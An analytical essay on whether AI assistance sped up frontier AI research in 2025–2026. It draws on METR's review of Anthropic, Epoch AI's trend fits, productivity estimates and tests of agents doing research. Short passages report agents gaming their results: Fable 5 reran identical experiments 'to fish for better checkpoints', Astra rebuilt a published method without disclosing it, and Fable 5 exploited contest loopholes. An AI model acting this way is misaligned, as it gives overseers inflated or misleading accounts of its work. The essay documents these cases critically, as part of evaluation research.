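Suppose a laboratory could finish a training run in one month by using all its chips together. It could do the runs one after another, or divide the chips among three staggered runs that each take three months. Either way, it would finish one model a month, with the same computation in each. If it does one run at a time, researchers have the previous month's finished model before they start the next run. If the runs overlap, the newest finished model is one they designed three months earlier, and two more are still in training. The completion dates are the same either way, but the laboratory learns from its results much sooner when it does one run at a time.

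Overlapping the development of successive models still makes sense when different stages need different resources. One team can prepare data for the next model while another pretrains the current one and a third tests the previous one. Overlapping also keeps expensive chips in use while people decide what to do next.

Anthropic's runs may have been short. A pretraining run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about 250,000 of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, so the same chips could have done 10^26 operations in about nine days. If Models 2, 3 and 4 were no bigger than most of the Claude models released in 2026, Anthropic could have trained them one after another and still finished at this rate. If they were much bigger, the runs are more likely to have overlapped. The details might show whether they did, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,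 saying that it could help other developers speed up.

Completion dates are still better evidence than release dates, because the delay between the two varies. OpenAI staggered the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), so its public launch date partly reflects a political decision. METR's list of Anthropic models also includes one from 2022 that the company never released.

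A change in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can look like a change in the pace of research. If a laboratory finishes one model in January and releases it in April, then finishes another in July and releases it in August, the releases are four months apart even though the models were finished six months apart. The laboratory seems faster only because it waited less before the second release.

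Leaving out unreleased models can also hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. It also raised the estimated rate of improvement in benchmark scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

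## What explains the acceleration since 2024

AI progress has sped up at least twice since the start of 2024. The first speed-up appeared that year in the best scores across the industry, and the second at Anthropic from about October 2025. Researchers usually look for an acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores of earlier models over time and another to those of later models, then comparing the slopes. Explaining the change requires other evidence, such as records of computation, interviews with researchers, or a comparison with models that lacked the suspected cause.

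### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, but OpenAI did not release the first, o1-preview, until September, five months after the break in the index. The fitting method may account for the mismatch. If the trend lines before and after the break have to meet, they can't show a sudden jump in scores, so the steeper line has to start before the jump to reach the high scores that follow it.

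Comparing models with and without reasoning gives better evidence. In a later data set from Epoch AI, the best score among models without reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 (GPT-4o) to 135.8 in February 2025 (a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash). That is about 9.5 points a year, not far above the old pace of 8. Reasoning models rose from 135.2 in September 2024 (o1-preview) to 154.0 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro), or about 16 points a year. They also started higher. In December 2024, o1 scored 142 while the best model without reasoning scored 135, a lead equal to most of a year's progress at the old pace. Rates calculated from pairs of models are rough, since the plausible range for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133.

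In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the finding on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Five of them show how much the candidates differ:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, then a new constant pace |
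| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The pace rises without limit as the date t₀ approaches |

A flexible curve can fit old data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For its own index, it fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured the prediction error over the following six months. It then added the next observation and repeated the test until the data ran out. Finally, it checked whether dropping observations changed which curve predicted best.

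The reasoning split, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep, fit best across the three measures that had sped up. A straight line fit WeirdML best. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit nearly as well on at least one measure, and they imply very different futures. For example, with b at 50, a hyperbolic score rises by 2.5 points between five and four years before t₀, by 8.3 points between three and two years before it, and by 25 points over the following year. The reasoning split would rise by the same amount in each of those years. The data up to early 2026 weren't enough to determine whether the pace had changed once or was still increasing.

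Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had created the acceleration. More releases add points to the later part of a chart, which can distort a fitted curve. In one version of the test, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive record scores and used the value for each day. If the record climbs steadily from 130 to 142 over a year, this method gives the same daily values whether laboratories got there in two releases or twelve. The broad conclusions held, so the 2024 acceleration isn't just a result of more frequent releases.

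The "reasoning" explanation for the acceleration covers several changes. Over the same few months, laboratories began using more computation when models answered questions, did more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Because these changes happened together, a curve fitted to dates can't show how much each contributed.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the test. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is nearly twice the original pace, a much bigger change than Epoch AI's 40%. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as the room to scale up reinforcement learning ran out, but at Anthropic, at least, progress got faster in 2026.

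### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to excerpts Mowshowitz published, they saw scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, figures on training computation, headcounts, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI agents had done on their own. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few requests it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked only from records and conversations and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

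The main public estimate comes from Anthropic's AECI, where scores since October 2025 have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it. dprkay (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart, put the new trend at about 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*. The earlier trend would then have been about 15 points a year, and the interval would put the new one between 23 and 43.

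That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. Under different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

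METR therefore based its conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR had reasons to expect no clear acceleration. Research tends to bring diminishing returns, and much of AI progress depends on growing computation, so unless computation grows faster, some other input has to grow remarkably fast to speed up overall progress.

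Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way, so an outsider who saw it might not have reached the same conclusion. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them partly on commercial grounds, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

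A dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows that small differences in these estimates can matter a great deal. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, but none of the methods described above is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

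### Dividing the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, though computation could still have contributed to progress. If Anthropic's training computation grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, that growth would have helped raise scores in both periods, but it could not explain why they rose faster in the second.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, and calls that figure subjective and very uncertain. The figure is a share of the increase in pace, not a share of the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so the pace would have been about 1.2 without the extra AI assistance. That assistance therefore made progress about 67% faster (2 ÷ 1.2). If the new pace was 1.3 instead, the same 80% share would mean that it made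 progress about 23% faster, and if the new pace was 3, that it more than doubled the pace. Anthropic was already using AI in its research before October 2025, so the full effect of AI, compared with using none, would be larger.

The other fifth includes hiring. Among the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it was not AI. The company's staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal polls, they rated their own productivity gains many times higher than METR's estimate of the company's speed-up, but METR gave those polls little weight.

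METR also thinks the causes changed over time, with factors other than AI probably playing a large role in late 2025 and AI's contribution growing during 2026. That order makes sense because a better AI research assistant takes time to affect finished models. dprkay guesses that an improvement in pretraining methods takes three to six months to show up in scores. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so it can hardly explain a change that began in October, even if Anthropic's staff had used it for some weeks before its release.

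### Why OpenAI gives a different answer

OpenAI credits the 2026 fall in its pretraining loss mainly to long-term research and computing investment, and "only in a smaller part to automation." It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Both companies' accounts could be true. OpenAI is explaining an improvement in base models, which can take years to prepare, and much of that preparation happened before AI agents were good enough to help. The AECI also reflects post-training, where a new idea can reach a finished model much sooner. If AI assistance helped post-training first, it would have raised Anthropic's benchmark scores before it much affected OpenAI's loss. The dates also differ, since OpenAI is explaining a whole year's curve and METR's 80% refers to October. OpenAI's remark about its newest models suggests that its own answer is moving in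 the same direction.

The two accounts of computation are also compatible. METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training computation, but did not publicly rule out more computation for experiments. OpenAI's "compute investments" could include both. The two companies' circumstances may also have differed. If gw is right that OpenAI was recovering from a stall in pretraining, Anthropic may have had no stall to recover from.

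Credit is also hard to divide between causes that multiply each other's effects. Suppose long-term research alone would make progress 1.4 times as fast, AI assistance alone would do the same, and together they make it 1.96 times as fast. Removing either one would slow the pace from 1.96 to 1.4, so by this measure each accounts for about 58% of the speed-up, and the two shares add up to about 117%. Two companies in this position could give opposite accounts of what "mostly" drove their progress without either getting a fact wrong.

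### Whether Anthropic was catching up

nostalgebraist proposed an explanation that needs no AI assistance at all. OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, about a year apart, but neither doubled it twice. If coding agents had sped up an industry that was already moving at double speed, the leading scores should now be rising about four times as fast as they did before 2024, and they aren't. Perhaps Anthropic only got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents for the 2024 speed-up, since the agents of that time were too weak.

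METR's view that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 is consistent with this explanation. But Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length, in February 2025, eight months before its pace changed. The explanation would have to account for why Anthropic took so long to scale the method up, and the reason might well be among the redacted details.

If a late scale-up of reinforcement learning explains the acceleration, the slope should change once and then hold steady or flatten as the room for scaling runs out, whereas AI assistance should steepen it each time the assistants improve. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice its old pace. This favours AI assistance, but it depends on a handful of recent models, some of which may share a pretrained model. Two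 of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score within two points of them, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models.

Anthropic's slow progress just before the break may also make the acceleration look larger. On Epoch AI's public index, its best score rose from 141.6 in February 2025 to 143.8 in August, which is only about 5 points a year. It rose by about 12.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, while OpenAI gained about 17 a year over roughly the same period, between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5. If Anthropic then sped up 1.9 times from its 12.5-point pace, it would be gaining about 24 points a year, or 1.4 times OpenAI's earlier pace. This calculation is only indicative, because it applies a ratio from Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's, but it suggests that a good part of the doubling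 could be Anthropic making up ground. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

### How one large model can bend a trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, belonged to a new class of model above the Opus line and scored far better than the Opus models released around the same time. A single jump like that can look like a change of pace. If scores rise by 15 points a year throughout, but one model halfway through the year raises every later score by an extra 8 points, a straight line fitted to that year's models has a slope of 15 + 1.5 × 8, or 27 points a year. Progress would appear 1.8 times as fast, although the underlying pace was the same before and after the jump.

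If Mythos was only a jump, its successors should fall further and further below the steep line. Anthropic's unreleased models stayed close to it, which makes a lasting change of pace more plausible, as Brinsa notes. A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. When dprkay refitted the data allowing for both, the pace after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from using Mythos, raised this to 1.69. Both figures are below METR's 1.9 but within its interval.

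Any explanation of the jump must also account for METR's finding of no faster growth in training computation, since a much larger model normally takes much more computation to train. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the long-run trend for training computation, while some of the Opus models released around it were well below it. If so, the jump partly reflects Anthropic's choice to release smaller models for a while.

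The Opus models have since been catching up, gaining about 35 points a year against 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. They can't keep that up for long without overtaking the larger models. One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. This would let Anthropic pass on the gains from one expensive model to several cheaper ones, so part of the steep slope during 2026 might come from the same advance appearing in several models.

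### Progress on tasks that are hard to grade

All of these measures depend heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. The three on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics. Laboratories chose to work on those subjects, and reinforcement learning works best on them because a program can check the answer. For the same reason, METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and was less sure that vaguer work had sped up as much.

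Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that benchmark trends badly mislead people about real work. Naam compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than on any test. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as a description of what AI can do in an office, but it is weaker evidence against an acceleration, because Naam compares progress in 2026 with forecasts for 2026. Testing whether progress on real work sped up would require the same internal data for 2024, when the agents could do so little of this work that there was hardly anything to record.

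The error could also go the other way. METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on graded tests, since customers pay for work they find useful. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd attributes most of the apparent acceleration to a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if one company starts with 10 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in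 the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

The same thing can happen on a chart of the best models. If a fast-improving laboratory overtakes a slower one, the record rises more steeply from then on, even if neither laboratory has sped up. Trends for single companies, such as METR's for Anthropic, avoid this problem.

### What would separate shorter cycles from larger gains

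These studies identify a faster pace and some of its causes, but they don't separate shorter cycles from larger gains. With the AECI slopes of 15 and 29 points a year, and an invented four-month cycle as the starting point, very different histories lead to the same acceleration:

| History | Time between generations | Gain per generation | Pace per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 months | 5 points | 15 points |
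| Only the cycle changed | About 2.1 months | 5 points | 29 points |
| Only the gain changed | 4 months | 9.7 points | 29 points |
| Both changed | 3 months | 7.25 points | 29 points |

Knowing what caused the acceleration would not necessarily show whether it came through shorter development cycles or larger gains per model. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas. Faster experiments could have either effect. If the company keeps training new models on the same schedule, each model will include more good ideas and so improve more on the last. If it trains a new model as soon as it has found the usual number of improvements, the cycle will be shorter.

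Separating the two would take a dated record of each generation: when researchers began designing it, when training started and finished, when staff could use it to build its successor, and how it scored on tests that stayed the same throughout. The record would also need to say which models share a base, so that nobody counts two versions of one model as two generations. The rest is arithmetic, because ratios that multiply have logarithms that add:

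*ln(pace ratio) = ln(gain ratio) + ln(old cycle length ÷ new cycle length)*

In the last row of the table, the shorter cycle contributes ln(4/3), or 0.29, and the larger gain contributes ln(7.25/5), or 0.37. Shorter cycles would then account for 44% of the acceleration.

A laboratory would have to run internal experiments to find out what AI assistance contributed to each part. It could give some teams last year's model as their assistant for a few months and see whether they finished fewer useful ideas than other teams. It could also retrain a small model without the changes that AI systems had proposed and measure how much worse it performed. METR had access to headcounts and records crediting progress to particular staff, which might support part of such an analysis, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data.

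## Whether faster experiments or better research judgement matters more

In each development cycle, someone has to think of an idea, write code to test it, find chips for the experiment and interpret the result. AI agents have made the coding much faster. How much this speeds up the whole cycle depends on how much the other steps slow it down, and on whether agents can supply good judgement as well as code.

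### A formula for research output

Economists describe a process like this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A simple one for AI research is

*R = L^a × C^(1−a)*

where R is research progress per month, L is labour, C is experiment compute, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labour matters. If a is 0.55, doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, and doubling compute alone raises it by 37%.

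The formula assumes that each input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which the mix of inputs shifts when their relative cost changes by 1%. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like nuts and bolts, so extra bolts are useless without more nuts. When σ is very high, one input can replace the other completely. The Cobb–Douglas formula above has an elasticity of 1. In AI research, σ depends on how well people who are short of chips can compensate by thinking harder, for example by designing smaller experiments or getting more out of old results.

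Judgement determines how much a laboratory learns from each experiment. Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month but time to code only 40, and one experiment in 20 yields a useful improvement. The team finds two improvements a month. If coding speed doubles, it finds four. If coding speed doubles again, the chips limit the team to 100 experiments and five improvements, and even faster coding adds nothing. But if better judgement raises the success rate to one in ten, the team finds ten improvements with the same chips.

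OpenAI may be moving towards that limit. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI said experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although its compute had also grown a lot. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

### Amdahl's law

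The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

*1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)*

If a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, making coding eight times faster cuts the same work to 22.5 hours, so the researcher can do 1.78 times as much. Even instant coding would only double output, because the other work would still take 20 hours. If coding were 80% of the work, the limit would be a fivefold increase.

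Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice, they change what they do when part of their work becomes faster. This change can take the gain past the law's limit, and it can also fill their week with work that wasn't worth doing before.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implied for their research. If coding is half the job and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. So an eightfold rise means that people changed their mix of work, much of the new code matters less than the old, or both.

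Kwa began by assuming that the new code was as good as the old. With coding as half the work and an elasticity of 1, eight times the code raises a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or 2.83. Other elasticities give nearly the same answer. Solving Kwa's equations for three of them gives:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
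|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to swap) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (easy to swap) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If coding is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers spend less of their time on it as it gets faster. Only an enormous speed-up could then explain so much code, and it would also free a lot of time for other work. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up could explain the same amount of code.

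The weak point is the assumption about quality. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, leaves 4.4 times as much real code and a gain of about 2.1 times. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, which would make the gain only about 1.6 times.

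Kwa replied that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code by the start of that period, so wordiness can't explain much of the later rise. This answers the concern about wordiness reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence about value, because people write more code of marginal value when code takes less effort to write. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times and acknowledged that others at METR disagreed.

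### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a reliable figure for the gain in staff productivity would overstate the change in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. In response, the AI safety group Redwood Research published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which explains how to convert such a gain into a change in the pace of progress.

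Redwood's estimate uses the production function above with a at 0.55. If staff work four times as fast with the same chips, research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and the other third to larger training runs, which don't grow any sooner because staff type faster. Overall progress therefore speeds up by ⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times. The same steps give:

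| Speed-up of all staff work | Speed-up of research | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.9 times |

The exponent is a guess. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would mean that staff working four times as fast makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. There is more disagreement about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring them to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold speed-up, which Redwood found very hard to believe.

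These figures concern what Redwood calls serial labour acceleration, in which every employee does everything faster, including thinking and meetings. Parallel labour acceleration, which means adding more employees of the same quality, is worth much less. Suppose a project has 12 steps that take a month each, and each step depends on the result of the one before. People working four times as fast would finish in three months if experiments didn't slow them down, but four times as many people at normal speed might still need most of the year.

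AI agents are partly like extra staff and partly like faster staff. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each using 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per day, up from 0.5, and more than two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Running more agents at once mostly increases how much work is done in parallel, but an agent also speeds up serial work when it finishes in an hour a task that used to hold up a project for a day.

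### Why staff report such large gains

The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that figure were a literal serial speed-up, overall progress would be nearly three times as fast under Redwood's formula. METR estimated that the pace had actually about doubled, and attributed most but not all of the increase to AI.

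Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not a gain for the company. Amdahl's law gives another reason for doubt. To make someone 12 times as productive at the same job, AI would have to remove about 92% of their working time. In August, Claude did most of the task from a general instruction in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to the company's own automation index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even if that 26% took people no time, they would have to do the remaining 74% about nine times as fast to become 12 times as productive.

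People may also be reporting how much faster they work rather than how much more valuable their work is. A researcher who makes twelve charts an hour instead of one is 12 times as fast at making charts, but if the first chart answered the question, the other eleven add very little value. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. Most respondents worked outside the leading laboratories and used older models than Anthropic's staff had in October.

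Self-reports have been wrong before. In METR's early-2025 trial, people overestimated AI's effect on task time by an average of 40 percentage points. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, so many developers refused to work without AI that METR (2026) considered the results only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. The refusals suggest that people value the tools highly, and METR thought the benefit had likely increased.

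Asking what people would give up may produce more careful answers. OpenAI asked research staff what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In Redwood's formula, losing 30% of compute slows research by about 15%, and staff would have to work 1.3 times as fast to make up for it. If a team lost 40% of its staff, the rest would have to work 1.7 times as fast. Both figures are far below 12. They are only a rough check, because they come from a different company and a team can postpone some experiments for three months without losing much.

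### Who chooses the experiments

At OpenAI, people still made most of the research decisions in autumn 2026. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully between about January and July needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that agents had cut the time needed to test experimental tools from several days to one, but still struggled with research judgement and with planning experiments. The agents' work sometimes looked finished but needed substantial correction.

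OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models had helped carry them out. Pretraining specialists said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Anthropic's position seems similar. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

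Researchers may find it easier to remember their own ideas than an agent's. Tests in which agents work alone avoid this problem.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), improves a model after pretraining by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training or had internet access during the test. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat.

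On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the best results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints." If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. A faster laboratory could do a hundred such runs, and its best score would on average be about 2.5 points too high. More experiments can therefore produce more false discoveries unless someone insists on a fair comparison.

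Epoch AI then tried newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None of these attempts matched the original score. Besides having the right idea, the agents had to recognize that a disappointing early result might come from a mistake in their own implementation.

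All of this concerns one method from one paper, and an agent might do better or worse on another.

### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers, asked an agent to write its own paper on each, and had researchers who wrote the originals grade the results like conference submissions. One question was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was given before. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full internet access.

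The agents handled the engineering, although nine of the eleven colleagues who had made a prediction expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

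The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting over.

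Both agents stopped before the original deadline with more than half their budget for model use unspent, and with papers that fell short of their own standard. Faster coding would not have helped them, since they already had time and money they couldn't put to good use. This is the best evidence so far that faster experiments don't make up for poor research judgement.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions in their own way, which might have made them harsher. They also graded only two papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them.

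### Where fast trials are enough

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions. Much of it may consist of improving a metric that everyone already trusts. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, each trial takes minutes and is judged by training time. Kirgis and colleagues cite a Prime Intellect result in which agents beat the contest's human baseline by searching automatically through training settings. When trials are this quick and the score is hard to dispute, an agent can try a thousand mediocre ideas and keep the few that help.

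Newer models have also improved quickly at this kind of work. Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives agents one chip for 24 hours to build a program that compresses data, and compares the result with an existing program that needs 1.2435 bits per byte. GPT-5.6 Sol's program needed 1.4285, while Claude Fable 5.2's needed 1.2505, closing about 96% of the gap between Sol's program and the existing one. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, and also led them in exploiting loopholes in the rules.

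The case for rapid iteration is strongest where small experiments reliably predict what will help a large model, as they often do for pretraining loss. They are less useful for judging whether a model has become more honest or whether an evaluation measures anything useful. A laboratory can run experiments on these questions all month without getting closer to an answer.

### What the mathematics results add

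Newer models have surpassed the ones that failed these tests and have done work that seems to require great originality. In August, OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to solve ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Finding the solutions took only about $2,000 worth of tokens at Sol's prices, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model then wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results make it hard to argue that AI systems can only carry out other people's ideas.

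But people chose the problems Astra worked on. Brown said that OpenAI had also tried other major problems and failed. Mowshowitz observed that often the only obstacle to a result is that nobody has asked the right question and let the model work. After OpenAI announced which problems Astra had solved, other models could solve some of them too.

Bad judgement also wastes less compute in mathematics than in model training. If a model pursues a hopeless proof, it wastes some tokens, and Lean rejects the result without any training run. A bad idea about how to train a model may fail only in the full-size run. A laboratory could still partly get around this problem by trying many more ideas at small scale, and models that reason this well about proofs may soon reason better about experiments. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers was still confident of being a better judge than the agents of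 which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

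## Whether training time will limit further acceleration

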